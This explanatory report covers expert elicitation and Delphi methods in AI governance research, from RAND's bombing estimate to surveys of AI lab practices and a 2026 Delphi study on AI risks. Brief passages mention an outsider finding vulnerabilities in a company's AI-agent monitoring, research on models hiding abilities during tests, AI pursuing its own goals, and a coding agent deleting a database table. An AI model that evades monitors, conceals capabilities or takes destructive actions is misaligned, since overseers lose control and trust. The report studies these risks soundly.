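# Expert elicitation and Delphi studies in AI governance research

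## How researchers ask experts when data are missing

Expert elicitation is any structured procedure for collecting judgements from people chosen for their knowledge. Researchers and public agencies use it when data are scarce. Resources' *respectability looming for expert judgment* describes a study of food-borne disease that the World Health Organization completed in 2016. In it, 74 experts working in 134 overlapping panels of about ten people estimated how readily pathogens pass through different foods in different parts of the world. In this report, a panel means the people whose judgements a study collects.

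A Delphi study is an expert survey in two or more anonymous rounds, in which panellists see a summary of the others' answers and may revise their own. Researchers use both expert elicitation and Delphi studies to study AI governance. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) defines AI governance as the overall framework of rules and standards for AI, including the practices of private AI companies.

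### Questions without data

Researchers can answer some questions about AI by collecting data, such as counting complaints about a hiring algorithm or measuring how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. They have almost no data on harms that have not happened. If no AI system has yet helped anyone black out a national power grid, five years without such an event would be likely whether the yearly chance were one in a hundred or one in a million. AI models also change in the meantime, so even a longer record would mostly cover systems that people no longer use.

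The effects of untested practices are also hard to measure. To learn whether outside audits before a model's release prevent accidents, a researcher would want to compare the number of serious accidents at many companies, some with audits and some without. But only a few companies build the most capable models, they change several practices at once, and the accidents that matter most are rare.

Waiting for better data can make a technology harder to regulate. Ojanen and colleagues cite a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described: the risks of a technology are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to regulate. Laws that take years to pass make the problem worse.

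When data are missing, somebody has to make a judgement, and expert elicitation at least records it. In *The Delphi Method*, written at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, Dalkey (1969) sorted the material that goes into decisions by how much evidence supports it. He called well-confirmed assertions knowledge and assertions with little or no support speculation. He called the broad area between them, where people have some grounds for belief but not enough, opinion. He complained that analysts usually kept to their data and left everything else to a last step named "interpretation of results", where they used judgement anyway, without any standards for it.

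Expert elicitation does not turn opinion into knowledge, and a single questionnaire on AI may cover most of Dalkey's scale. An expert asked whether audits catch dangerous flaws can draw on experience from aviation, finance and software security. The same expert has much less to go on when asked about a system far more capable than any that exists, but gives both answers on the same five-point rating scale.

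Researchers ask many experts because often nobody can tell who the best one is. Dalkey pointed out that a group holds at least as much relevant information as any of its members, and at least as much misinformation, so the quality of the group's answer depends on the aggregation, the rule that combines many individual judgements into one figure. The median, the middle answer when all are sorted by size, is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel. If the true value lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and the same holds in reverse if the truth lies below. The mean has a similar property: its error is never larger than the average error of the individuals. These guarantees are weak, because if all the experts err in the same direction, so does their median.

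### The RAND experiment

The Delphi method came out of Cold War planning. RAND became an independent non-profit institution in 1948, chiefly to advise the US Air Force, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. At RAND, Norman Dalkey and the mathematician Olaf Helmer asked seven experts a question whose answer could not be found in existing records. The experts were to take the position of a Soviet planner, choose the best set of American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount.

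In *The Delphi Method*, a collection that became a standard reference, Linstone and Turoff (1975) noted that the alternative to the original Delphi study was costly data collection and a computer model almost too large for the machines of the early 1950s. Subjective estimates of Soviet intelligence and policy would still have dominated the model's results. Linstone and Turoff thought this justification for asking experts still held for many Delphi studies of their own day. It also applies to a model of AI accidents whose main inputs are guesses.

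The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, who all answered anonymously. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the process as a series of in-depth questionnaires with controlled opinion feedback in between. Estimates in the first round ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. There were five rounds, about a week apart, and by the last one the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360, while the median had risen from 200 to 276, according to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you*.

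The median rose, although it would have stayed near 200 if the panellists had simply moved toward the first round's middle answer. An argument may have persuaded them, or the very high estimates may have pulled them up, but seven people are too few to tell which. Nobody could have checked the result without fighting the war. FactorDaily adds that the panellists had a week between rounds in which they could have talked to one another, and that they may have agreed on a wrong number.

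The bombing estimate also came from only one panel, so it was not checked against the judgment of a second group. Dalkey later argued that when an analyst relies on expert opinion, agreement between separate groups of equally competent experts plays much the same part as reproducibility in a laboratory.

Heise online dates RAND's first report on the exercise to November 1951, whereas Dalkey said he and Helmer introduced repeated rounds with feedback in 1953. The work stayed secret for about a decade. Khodyakov (2023), a social scientist at RAND, lists the 1963 paper as the first journal article on the method. By then Helmer was turning to civilian subjects. In 1964 he and T. J. Gordon published a long-range forecasting study on six topics, including automation, population control and space. Panellists suggested possible developments and then estimated the year by which each had a 50 per cent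 chance of occurring. Companies began using the technique to forecast technology, and in 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished or under way.

Delphi changed as it spread. Linstone and Turoff declined to define it strictly and called it a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem. They listed uses far from forecasting, such as weighing budgets and setting out the pros and cons of policy options. Many questions in AI governance are also about what a company or a government should do, so no future event will show whether the panel was right.

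### Four features and the faults they address

The designers of Delphi had several complaints about committees, the older way of pooling expertise. Dalkey wrote that whoever talks most sways the group, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves the interests of members or factions while appearing to concern the problem. Members also conform to the majority, as the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown in experiments where people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. Sustainability Methods quotes a further complaint from Dalkey and Helmer, that people who confront each other directly tend to defend a position once they have taken it.

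Panellists are anonymous to one another so that dominant members don't sway the rest. A panellist may read that someone estimated 5,000 bombs, but not whether that person was the most senior on the panel or the most junior. The organisers usually know who gave each answer. Ojanen and colleagues, for instance, recorded names because they needed to see who had answered twice.

Repeated rounds address entrenched positions by letting each panellist answer the question again after an interval and change an estimate, say from 5,000 to 300, without publicly backing down. The number of rounds varies. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a standard procedure with four questionnaires, while many later studies use only two or three.

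Controlled feedback is meant to cut out irrelevant talk. Between rounds, the organisers send the panel a summary, typically the median and the quartiles, which are the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers. In Helmer-Hirschberg's procedure, the organisers then invite anyone outside the middle half to defend or reconsider their answer, and can pass the reasons on to the other panellists. Panellists learn about each other only through the summary, which gives the organisers a power that no committee chair has. Linstone and Turoff counted organisers imposing their own preconceptions on the panel and summarising its answers badly among the common causes of failed Delphi studies.

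The statistical summary is meant to reduce pressure to conform. The group's answer is calculated, for example as the median of the last round, so nobody has to sign a joint statement and a dissenter's number counts as much as any other. Dalkey expected that the final answers might still vary widely. However, panellists who see the median know where the majority stands, which brings back some of the pressure. In Dalkey's own trials with students, the anonymous procedure was more accurate than discussion more often than not, but these trials used almanac questions with known answers.

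### Six ways of asking

Researchers use several other procedures for the same questions as Delphi, and writers on AI do not always distinguish between them. The procedures differ in who answers, how often they answer, and whether participants learn anything from one another.

| Procedure | Who answers | How often | Do participants learn from each other? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-round expert survey | People chosen for their knowledge | Once | No | A spread of separate opinions |
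| Delphi study | A panel of experts | Two or more rounds | Yes, through anonymous summaries | A group answer and the spread that remains |
| Policy Delphi | A panel chosen for its differing views | Two or more rounds | Yes, through summaries of positions and reasons | The range of positions and the grounds for each |
| Forecasting tournament | Volunteers or recruits, experts or not | Often repeatedly, until the outcome is known | Sometimes, in teams or by seeing others' forecasts | Probabilities that organisers can score |
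| Opinion poll | A sample meant to represent a population | Once, or again with a new sample | No | The share of people holding each view |
| Deliberative or community consultation | Members of the public, or people whom a system affects | One meeting or many | Yes, by talking | Recommendations, priorities, sometimes new questions |

A policy Delphi resembles a standard Delphi study in form, but it aims to bring out the range of positions on a policy question and the reasons for them, without seeking consensus. Ojanen and colleagues ran one on European AI policy in 2024. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Respondents rated separately how likely and how desirable predicted outcomes were, such as the EU setting up citizen panels on AI. Contrary to usual Delphi practice, the organisers reported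 only general findings from the first round, did not ask anyone to revise an earlier answer, and admitted new people to the second round. On a strict definition, the study is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi.

Forecasting tournaments need questions that events will settle. A tournament could include "Will anyone publish a working way around this model's safeguards within 30 days of its release?" but not "Should the company release the model?" The best-known team, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, won a five-year contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

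In community consultation, researchers ask affected people what they know and prefer, and may let them help set the questions. In the other procedures, the organisers usually write the questions, although a Delphi study may open with a round in which panellists propose their own items.

### One question asked twice

A hypothetical example shows what the extra rounds of a Delphi study do. A company has finished a new AI model, and a researcher asks nine experts how many weeks, if any, the company should delay its release. In a one-round survey, they answer 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, 8, 12, 26 and 52. The median is four weeks, and the middle half of the answers runs from two to twelve. If the researcher published at this point, a newspaper might report that experts favour a month's delay, but readers could not tell whether the expert who answered 52 knew something alarming or had misunderstood the question.

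In a Delphi study, the nine panellists would receive the median and the quartiles, and the four outside the middle half would have to explain their answers. Suppose one of the two who answered 0 writes that a rival's model with the same abilities is already free to download, so a delay would protect nobody. The other trusts the company's own tests. The panellist who answered 26, a biologist, says an outside laboratory would need six months to check whether the model helps people make dangerous pathogens. The panellist who answered 52 had taken "release" to mean publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, which the company could never call back.

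For the third round, the researcher rewrites the question to specify that customers will reach the model only through the company's servers, shares the experts' reasons anonymously, and asks everyone again. The answers are now 0, 4, 4, 6, 8, 8, 10, 12 and 26 weeks. The median has doubled to eight weeks, and the middle half of the answers runs from four to ten.

The panellists did not all change their answers for the same reason. The one who came down from 52 to 12 was answering a different question the second time. Those who moved up from two or four weeks may have found the biologist's argument persuasive, or may have felt uneasy about standing apart from the group, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. The biologist and the panellist who thinks delay is useless kept their original answers, but their disagreement is now specifically about whether the rival's model really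 offers the same help, which someone could test. A one-round survey with a comment box would have collected the same reasons, but it would not have shown them to the other eight panellists and asked for a second answer.

This gain takes time, and experts can drop out between rounds. Of the 22 experts who answered the first round of the European policy Delphi, 12 answered the second. If the biologist in the invented panel had left after round one, the panel would have lost the argument that may have led to many of the later changes in its answers.

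More rounds also don't solve the problem that questions about what "should" happen can mix facts with value judgements. A biologist has an advantage in estimating how long a laboratory test takes, but how much risk outsiders should bear so that a company can sell its product sooner is a value judgement. Dalkey thought such judgements were vaguer and closer to the speculative end of his scale. A careful organiser would ask the panel about the two separately, and might also put the second question to people outside the panel.

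## Expert agreement on best practices for AI companies

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports an early one-round survey on what AI companies should do to reduce the risks of their work. The researchers, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted to find out which practices already had wide support, to give companies, standards bodies and legislators a starting point. They asked about "AGI labs", meaning companies that try to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have that goal, and the researchers included Microsoft and Meta because they do similar work.

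### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

The researchers invited a purposive sample of 92 people with relevant knowledge, and 51 of them responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements (30 compulsory, 20 optional) about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". The median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement if that person rated all 50.

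On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each statement, and the mean rating was 1.39. Respondents disagreed in only 103 of 2,285 answers (4.5%), or about two per person. Seven statements reached 98% agreement, including those on risk assessments before a model's release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party model audits, safety restrictions on how people use a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws. Nobody disagreed with risk assessment before release, and 47 of the 51 respondents strongly agreed with it.

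Even the least popular statements had positive mean scores. Notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model scored lowest, at 0.4, and was the only practice that fewer than half of respondents supported. Not releasing a model much more capable than any existing one scored 0.6, and letting researchers from other labs scrutinise a model before release scored 0.7. Notifying a state actor and notifying people whom a model will harm both scored 0.9.

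Notifying affected parties scored low more because respondents were unsure than because they opposed it. Of the 36 people who answered that optional question, 20 agreed, 2 disagreed, 6 were neutral and 8 said they didn't know. Some may have wondered how a company could identify everyone a general-purpose model might harm. A quarter of respondents also chose "I don't know" for enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks together. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many had never heard of it.

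### Did lab employees agree more?

Employees of AGI labs seemed the most enthusiastic, even though the practices would bind their own employers. The 25 lab employees gave a mean rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for the 13 people from civil society (think tanks and non-profits) and 1.16 for the 13 academics. Schuett and colleagues suggested that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. But they had taken some of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, so lab employees were partly rating their own companies' practices and plans.

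The difference between labs and each of the other groups was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the ratings for all the statements, but not for any single statement. The pooled test used about 1,100 ratings from lab employees, whereas a test of one statement compared at most 25 people with 13, and often fewer. Because fifty tests will produce some large gaps by chance, the researchers also applied a correction, under which the clearest gap counted as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in a thousand times. Lab employees rated notifying a state actor before release at 0.5 and academics rated it at 1.5, but even that gap was not significant.

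Pooling is also flawed because it treats 1,100 ratings from 25 people as 1,100 independent opinions. A person who marks "strongly agree" on every statement is counted up to fifty times, so the overall difference looks more certain than it is.

The survey's appendix gives each group's mean for every statement. Averaging these means gives a different ranking, with academics at about 1.45, lab employees at 1.42 and civil society at 1.34. The appendix includes only 11 academics and 11 people from civil society, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the number of lab employees is unchanged at 25. It would be unwise to rely on the claim that labs agreed most.

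The groups may have differed more in which practices they liked. Lab employees rated scrutiny by other labs 1.2, while academics rated it 0.3 and civil society 0.2. Lab employees were also less supportive than the other groups of pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.4 against 1.9). Perhaps they prefer oversight by their peers to rules that could stop their work. However, these are the widest gaps out of fifty, and it is easy to find an explanation for gaps picked that way.

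### From agreement to best practice

Schuett and colleagues described a simple path by which a practice becomes law: companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write them into statutes. They meant their survey to help best practices emerge. They also encouraged labs to check their own conduct against the list and said regulators could use the results to decide which provisions to include. To go from the survey to a claim that some practice is best practice, a reader needs an argument like this:

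1. Most of the experts agreed that companies should adopt the practice.
2. They all had roughly the same practice in mind.
3. They knew enough to judge whether it reduces risk.
4. They thought it worth its cost, including whatever a company would have to give up for it.
5. No practice missing from the list would do the job better.

The survey supports only the claim that most of this panel agreed. The rest of the argument has to come from elsewhere.

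Respondents probably had different practices in mind, because the statements were worded abstractly. One popular statement, that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", scored 1.8, but hardly anyone would disagree with it. More specific ways of restricting a release scored lower: 1.3 for releasing a model in stages and 1.2 for offering it only through the company's own interface, even though labs would only have to "strongly consider" the latter. The statements also gave no timeframe, so some respondents may have thought of the coming year and others of a time when AGI is close.

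Schuett and colleagues accepted that abstract wording had probably raised agreement, but they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argued that researchers can first find the ideas that have broad support and then work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of using the survey to set an agenda, but it does not justify citing the 98% as support for one particular kind of audit, because respondents were not asked about that kind.

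In 2023, 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Several companies have since published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them. OpenAI promises to halt development when a model reaches the company's critical threshold. Meta's promise applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might not apply if a rival's model already offered the same help. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down. All three could claim to follow the 2023 statement, yet they would stop in different circumstances.

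The researchers also did not ask respondents for their reasons. A respondent might strongly agree with audits because they had seen one catch a dangerous flaw, or because they think audits sound prudent. Both answers count equally in the results, although they are very different kinds of evidence. The researchers acknowledged this gap and wanted later studies to explore experts' reasoning.

Respondents did not have to weigh costs either. They could strongly agree with all fifty practices without deciding which to drop if a company could afford only twenty. Some of the practices also conflict. For instance, the list included both letting researchers from rival labs examine an unreleased model and protecting models from industrial espionage, and the first makes the second harder.

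When asked what was missing from the list, respondents proposed 50 more practices, as many as the survey contained. Some were variations on existing statements, but others were new, such as protecting whistleblowers and disclosing where training data comes from.

None of the original 50 statements covers consulting the public. The closest is about notifying people whom a model will harm, which a company could do without listening to any reply. Respondents went further in three proposals, suggesting that labs take part in citizens' assemblies on questions such as how much risk is acceptable, involve the public and civil society in deciding which risks to consider, and set up ways for affected communities to give feedback. Nobody rated these proposals, so the survey cannot show whether the panel as a whole would have backed them. Schuett and colleagues wrote that best practices should be developed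 inclusively, using surveys of the public and participatory methods.

### Surveys with reasons and choices

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* that the 2023 survey was purely quantitative and so gave little insight into why experts agreed. For their own survey, they invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination, and 76 completed it. Respondents rated how well each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk under the EU's AI Act, and could explain their ratings. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

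Three measures stood out. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For risk assessments before release, 70% to 86% agreed, and for third-party audits, 62% to 87% did. Almost two-thirds of the experts included audits among the ten measures they chose.

The written answers ran to about 120 pages and are more useful than the percentages. Supporters of audits valued an unbiased outside view, but they also warned that auditors have no standard methods, that auditors must be independent and skilled, and that audits may be poor at catching harms that develop slowly. Anyone drafting a rule on audits would need to address each of these points, which can't be inferred from the rating of 1.8 alone.

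Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Some respondents complained that these were big "ifs". The ratings therefore describe how measures might work under good conditions, which many countries may not have. The researchers warned that agreement did not amount to support for adopting a measure, since they had not fully considered costs. Respondents had to choose ten measures, which forced them to set some priorities, but each measure counted as one choice regardless of its cost.

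The later survey is only partly an independent check on the earlier one, because Uuk and colleagues cited the 2023 paper as a source for 15 of their 27 measures and Noemi Dreksler worked on both studies. But only 8% of the 2024 respondents came from industry, while about half of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs, so support for audits and risk assessments doesn't depend on surveying a large share of lab employees. The 2024 survey also tested whistleblower protection, which was not among the 2023 statements. Between 66% and 75% of respondents thought it would be effective, which suggests that a good practice can be missing from a list simply because the researchers didn't think to include it.

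### A ranking built on three answers

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked research topics using a similar method, citing the 2023 survey as an inspiration. Three of the eight researchers, including O'Brien, worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked respondents which areas of technical research would do most to prevent severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Respondents rated each area's importance and its tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

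Unlike the 2023 statements, the tractability question specified a budget, so respondents had to consider what a limited sum could achieve. But only 53 of the 515 people invited took part. The survey covered 105 research areas, and most respondents rated only the few they knew. Twenty-nine areas received too few answers to rank.

Research on predicting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first with a score of 21.25, based on three ratings for importance and four for tractability. All three importance ratings were the maximum of 5. If one had been a 4, the score would have fallen to about 19.8 and the topic would have ranked third. Research on uncovering abilities that a model hides during tests ranked sixth, but 16 people rated it, so its high score is much better supported.

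O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate areas in which they had expertise. The respondents therefore understood the subject, but they may have overrated their own field, and nobody could check because the survey was anonymous. The researchers described the results as directional and said readers should treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many, yet they wrote of "strong expert consensus" in their summary for funders. The survey deliberately excluded governance and sociotechnical research, so its ranking cannot show that experts prefer technical work to either. For future studies, the researchers recommended public surveys or participatory workshops.

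### Narrower questions in 2026

Some researchers have since looked at more specific questions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) combined a survey of 93 people with 17 interviews to assess how useful research with human participants is for AI safety and ethics. Participation was open to anyone who identified as working on relevant research, including independent researchers and governance practitioners who may not publish. Respondents considered how well methods with and without human participants would address four risk scenarios.

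Interviews can also reveal doubts about an idea that does well in a survey. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 specialists about AI systems that take over AI research. The interviewees were sceptical of red lines (fixed limits that developers must not cross) and preferred measures that make companies more transparent. In the 2024 survey, between 51% and 78% of respondents agreed that red lines set by a third party would reduce risk. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two groups answered different questions. Uuk and colleagues told their survey respondents to assume enforcement, whereas the interviewees may have doubted that anyone would enforce a red line.

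Consulting a wider range of experts might also reduce agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods would best address them. The paper predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but expresses hope for some unexpected common ground. Nobody has shown that this prediction is correct, but if it is, the near-unanimity of 2023 depended heavily on the particular experts and statements involved.

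Some documents called a consensus are drafted jointly rather than based on surveys. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) grew out of a conference and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Such a text can show what its contributors were willing to put their names to, but not how many privately disagreed with each point.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

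Many of the 2023 practices now appear in company frameworks, though how many depends on how strictly one counts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, records whether each of twelve frameworks covers a topic. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, instead scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The table compares some of their results with the level of agreement in 2023.

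| Practice in the 2023 survey | Agreed in 2023 | The twelve frameworks in December 2025 | Source for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety restrictions after release | 98% | All twelve describe safeguards | METR |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 98% | Nine say when or how often they will test | METR |
| Protection against espionage | 97% | Eleven cover the security of model weights | METR |
| Pausing development of dangerous models | 92% | Eight set conditions for halting development | METR |
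| Internal audit team | 86% | Seven score 0%; the highest score is 50% | Stelling and colleagues |
| Board risk committee | 81% | Nine score 10% or less | Stelling and colleagues |
| Chief risk officer | 79% | Eight score 0%; only Anthropic describes such a post in detail | Stelling and colleagues |

Companies seem more willing to promise safeguards than to appoint someone inside the company to challenge its leaders. Part of this contrast arises because METR and Stelling and colleagues counted differently. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for a clear commitment to halt. Their overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

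Stelling and colleagues found that no company's framework documented a process for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input for that decision.

Some of these promises now have legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Both laws build on the kind of testing that 98% of the 2023 panel supported.

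The survey didn't necessarily cause any of this. Labs were assessing risks and using red teams before it, and the researchers had taken some of the survey's statements from existing practice. Stelling and colleagues say the 2023 survey found broad support for many of the practices in their criteria, but they took the criteria mainly from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

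Using these practices can provide evidence that ratings cannot. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This single case shows that an outsider can find flaws a company has missed, but not how many accidents outside testing prevents.

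## How a Delphi study reaches consensus on AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts could respond to each other's arguments. The surveys of company practices did not allow this because they asked each expert only once. The Delphi study asked which of 24 AI risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable to each one, and who is most responsible for dealing with it. The risks range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

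### Three rounds in three months

In September 2025, the panellists gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October they saw how the others had answered and could revise their ratings, and in November they had another chance to do so. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a much larger share than stayed on in the European policy Delphi.

For each risk, panellists estimated how severe the harm would be in two scenarios, rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy are, and rated how responsible each of the seven actors is. That makes 28 ratings per risk, or 672 for the whole list, in addition to the severity estimates. The researchers asked panellists to rate only the risks they said they knew about, which came to about eight on average. As a result, 163 panellists rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, 120 rated dangerous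 capabilities, and only 34 rated environmental harm.

No severity estimate in the study therefore rests on 272 answers, and comparing two risks also means comparing two groups of people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The whole panel answered only one question about the full list of risks, in which they named the three that concerned them most.

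Between rounds, panellists saw a histogram of the ratings, the other panellists' anonymous comments, and a summary of those comments written by a language model. One such summary, in the paper's supplement, condenses 12 comments on the risk that an AI system pursues its own goals into a paragraph. According to the summary, most of the experts expect serious harm, but some argue that AI has no real goals. One panellist quoted the summary and argued against the claim that AI has no real goals. If a coding agent deletes a table from a company's database while working through its own checklist, the panellist wrote, it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one.

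Panellists could check a summary against the full comments, but someone with eight risks to rate may not have read every comment.

Questionnaires in later rounds were pre-filled with each panellist's previous answers. This saved time, but it makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret, because the panellist may have read the objections and rejected them or just clicked through to the next page.

### Spreading 100 points over five levels

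To assess severity, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked panellists to divide 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each was over the next five years. Someone who expected either very little harm or a disaster could put points at both ends. On an ordinary five-point scale, they would have had to pick one end or give a misleading answer in the middle.

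The researchers then calculated an average severity for each risk. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example with 20 points on negligible (level 1), 30 on minor (2), 30 on substantial (3), 15 on severe (4) and 5 on catastrophic (5):

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

This average discards much of the information in the points. A panellist who puts all 100 points on "substantial" gets the same score, 3, as one who puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". The formula also treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, although the first means worse injuries and the second can mean a million deaths.

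The study's best-known figures are the average number of points that panellists put on "catastrophic". For dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5 points, which the researchers report as a 21.5% probability. This is not the percentage of experts who expect a catastrophe, because panellists did not have to choose a single level. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's project web page, *AI Priority Risk View*, misleadingly describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic".

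The typical panellist may have given a figure far from the 21.5% average. For example, five people average 21.5 points if four give 5 points each and the fifth gives 87.5. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists differed sharply over how many points to put on "catastrophic", so some of the averages may come from splits like this.

### Eighteen risks above 10%

Panellists considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The panellists' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

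| Risk | Experts who rated it | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI "races") | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

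Inequality and unemployment was the fifth risk that stayed above 10% with mitigations, at 11%. The 17% figure for environmental harm comes from the trade publication PPC Land.

The ranking of the risks is less certain than it may appear in the table. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied at an average severity of 3.49, followed by power centralisation at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. Differences this small could easily disappear with another set of experts. Environmental harm was not among the top five for severity, but its estimated chance of catastrophe was higher than the 12.8% for false information.

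The count of 18 is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different sample of similar experts might have put that risk below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk above or below it.

Readers cannot add the risks together, because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, however they cause harm, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the event could count under both. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same event would trigger all of them, the chance might be no higher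 than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not ask panellists for a combined figure and cautioned against inferring one.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Some of the largest falls in the chance of catastrophe were for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, the two highest risks. Saeri and colleagues suggested that experts may find these risks easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that high numbers have more room to fall. The last explanation cannot account for all the differences, because competitive dynamics and environmental harm started at nearly the same level, but mitigations lowered the first by about ten percentage points and the second by about five.

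It is also unclear which mitigations the panellists had in mind. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a share of national income, would steer people's answers. One panellist expected much of the reduction to come from slower AI progress and from rules that force companies to improve their internal security. Another objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry does not cut costs on safety. The 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore averages over different policies. The Delphi study cannot help a government choose between those policies, unlike the survey by Uuk and colleagues, which asked about specific measures.

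### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Panellists rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. They judged AI users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable. Affected stakeholders are people who bear the effects of AI systems whether or not they use or build them, though the study counted users separately. Both groups had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while companies that supply computing power and data mostly had a median of 2. The panel considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors.

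The experts assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups had median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks, compared with 2 or 3 for affected stakeholders. Saeri and colleagues compared this with aviation and medicines, where the public is most exposed to failures but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main duty to prevent them.

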